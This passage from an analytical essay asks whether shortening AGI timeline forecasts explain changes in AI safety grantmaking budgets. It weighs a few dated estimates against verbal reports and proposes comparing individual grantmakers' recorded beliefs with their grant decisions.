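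On these figures, the odds of arrival by 2036 rose at most fivefold between 2016 and 2022, and probably less, because Karnofsky gave only a minimum. The expert survey's date barely moved over the same period, so someone using the survey to test the forecast-update account would have started out believing there was almost no update to study.

Three estimates by two people are not enough for a mediation analysis, and the clearest change among them had no immediate effect on the budget. Cotra attributed much of her 2022 revision to new reasoning, so only part of that change would count towards a. After 2022 the evidence is mostly verbal. Moskovitz, Berger and the head of AI safety grantmaking have all said that their timelines shortened, but none gave a dated series of probabilities for the same event.

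Comparing grantmakers would be more useful than comparing years. Two people at the same foundation in the same month have seen the same AI results and work for the same donors. If one of them expects AGI much earlier and makes different grants, neither milestones nor share prices can easily explain the difference. In 2023, the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%, which is enough disagreement to study. Coefficient Giving's technical team made over 200 grants in 2025, so a record of who approved each one and what that person believed at the time would contain far more information than ten yearly totals.

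Such a record would also be imperfect evidence, because people's beliefs can affect which jobs they take. A grantmaker with short timelines is more likely to join a team that plans for early AGI, and her grants would then reflect the team's purpose as well as her own forecast. The best comparisons would follow people who changed their estimates while staying in the same job, using estimates recorded before each grant decision.
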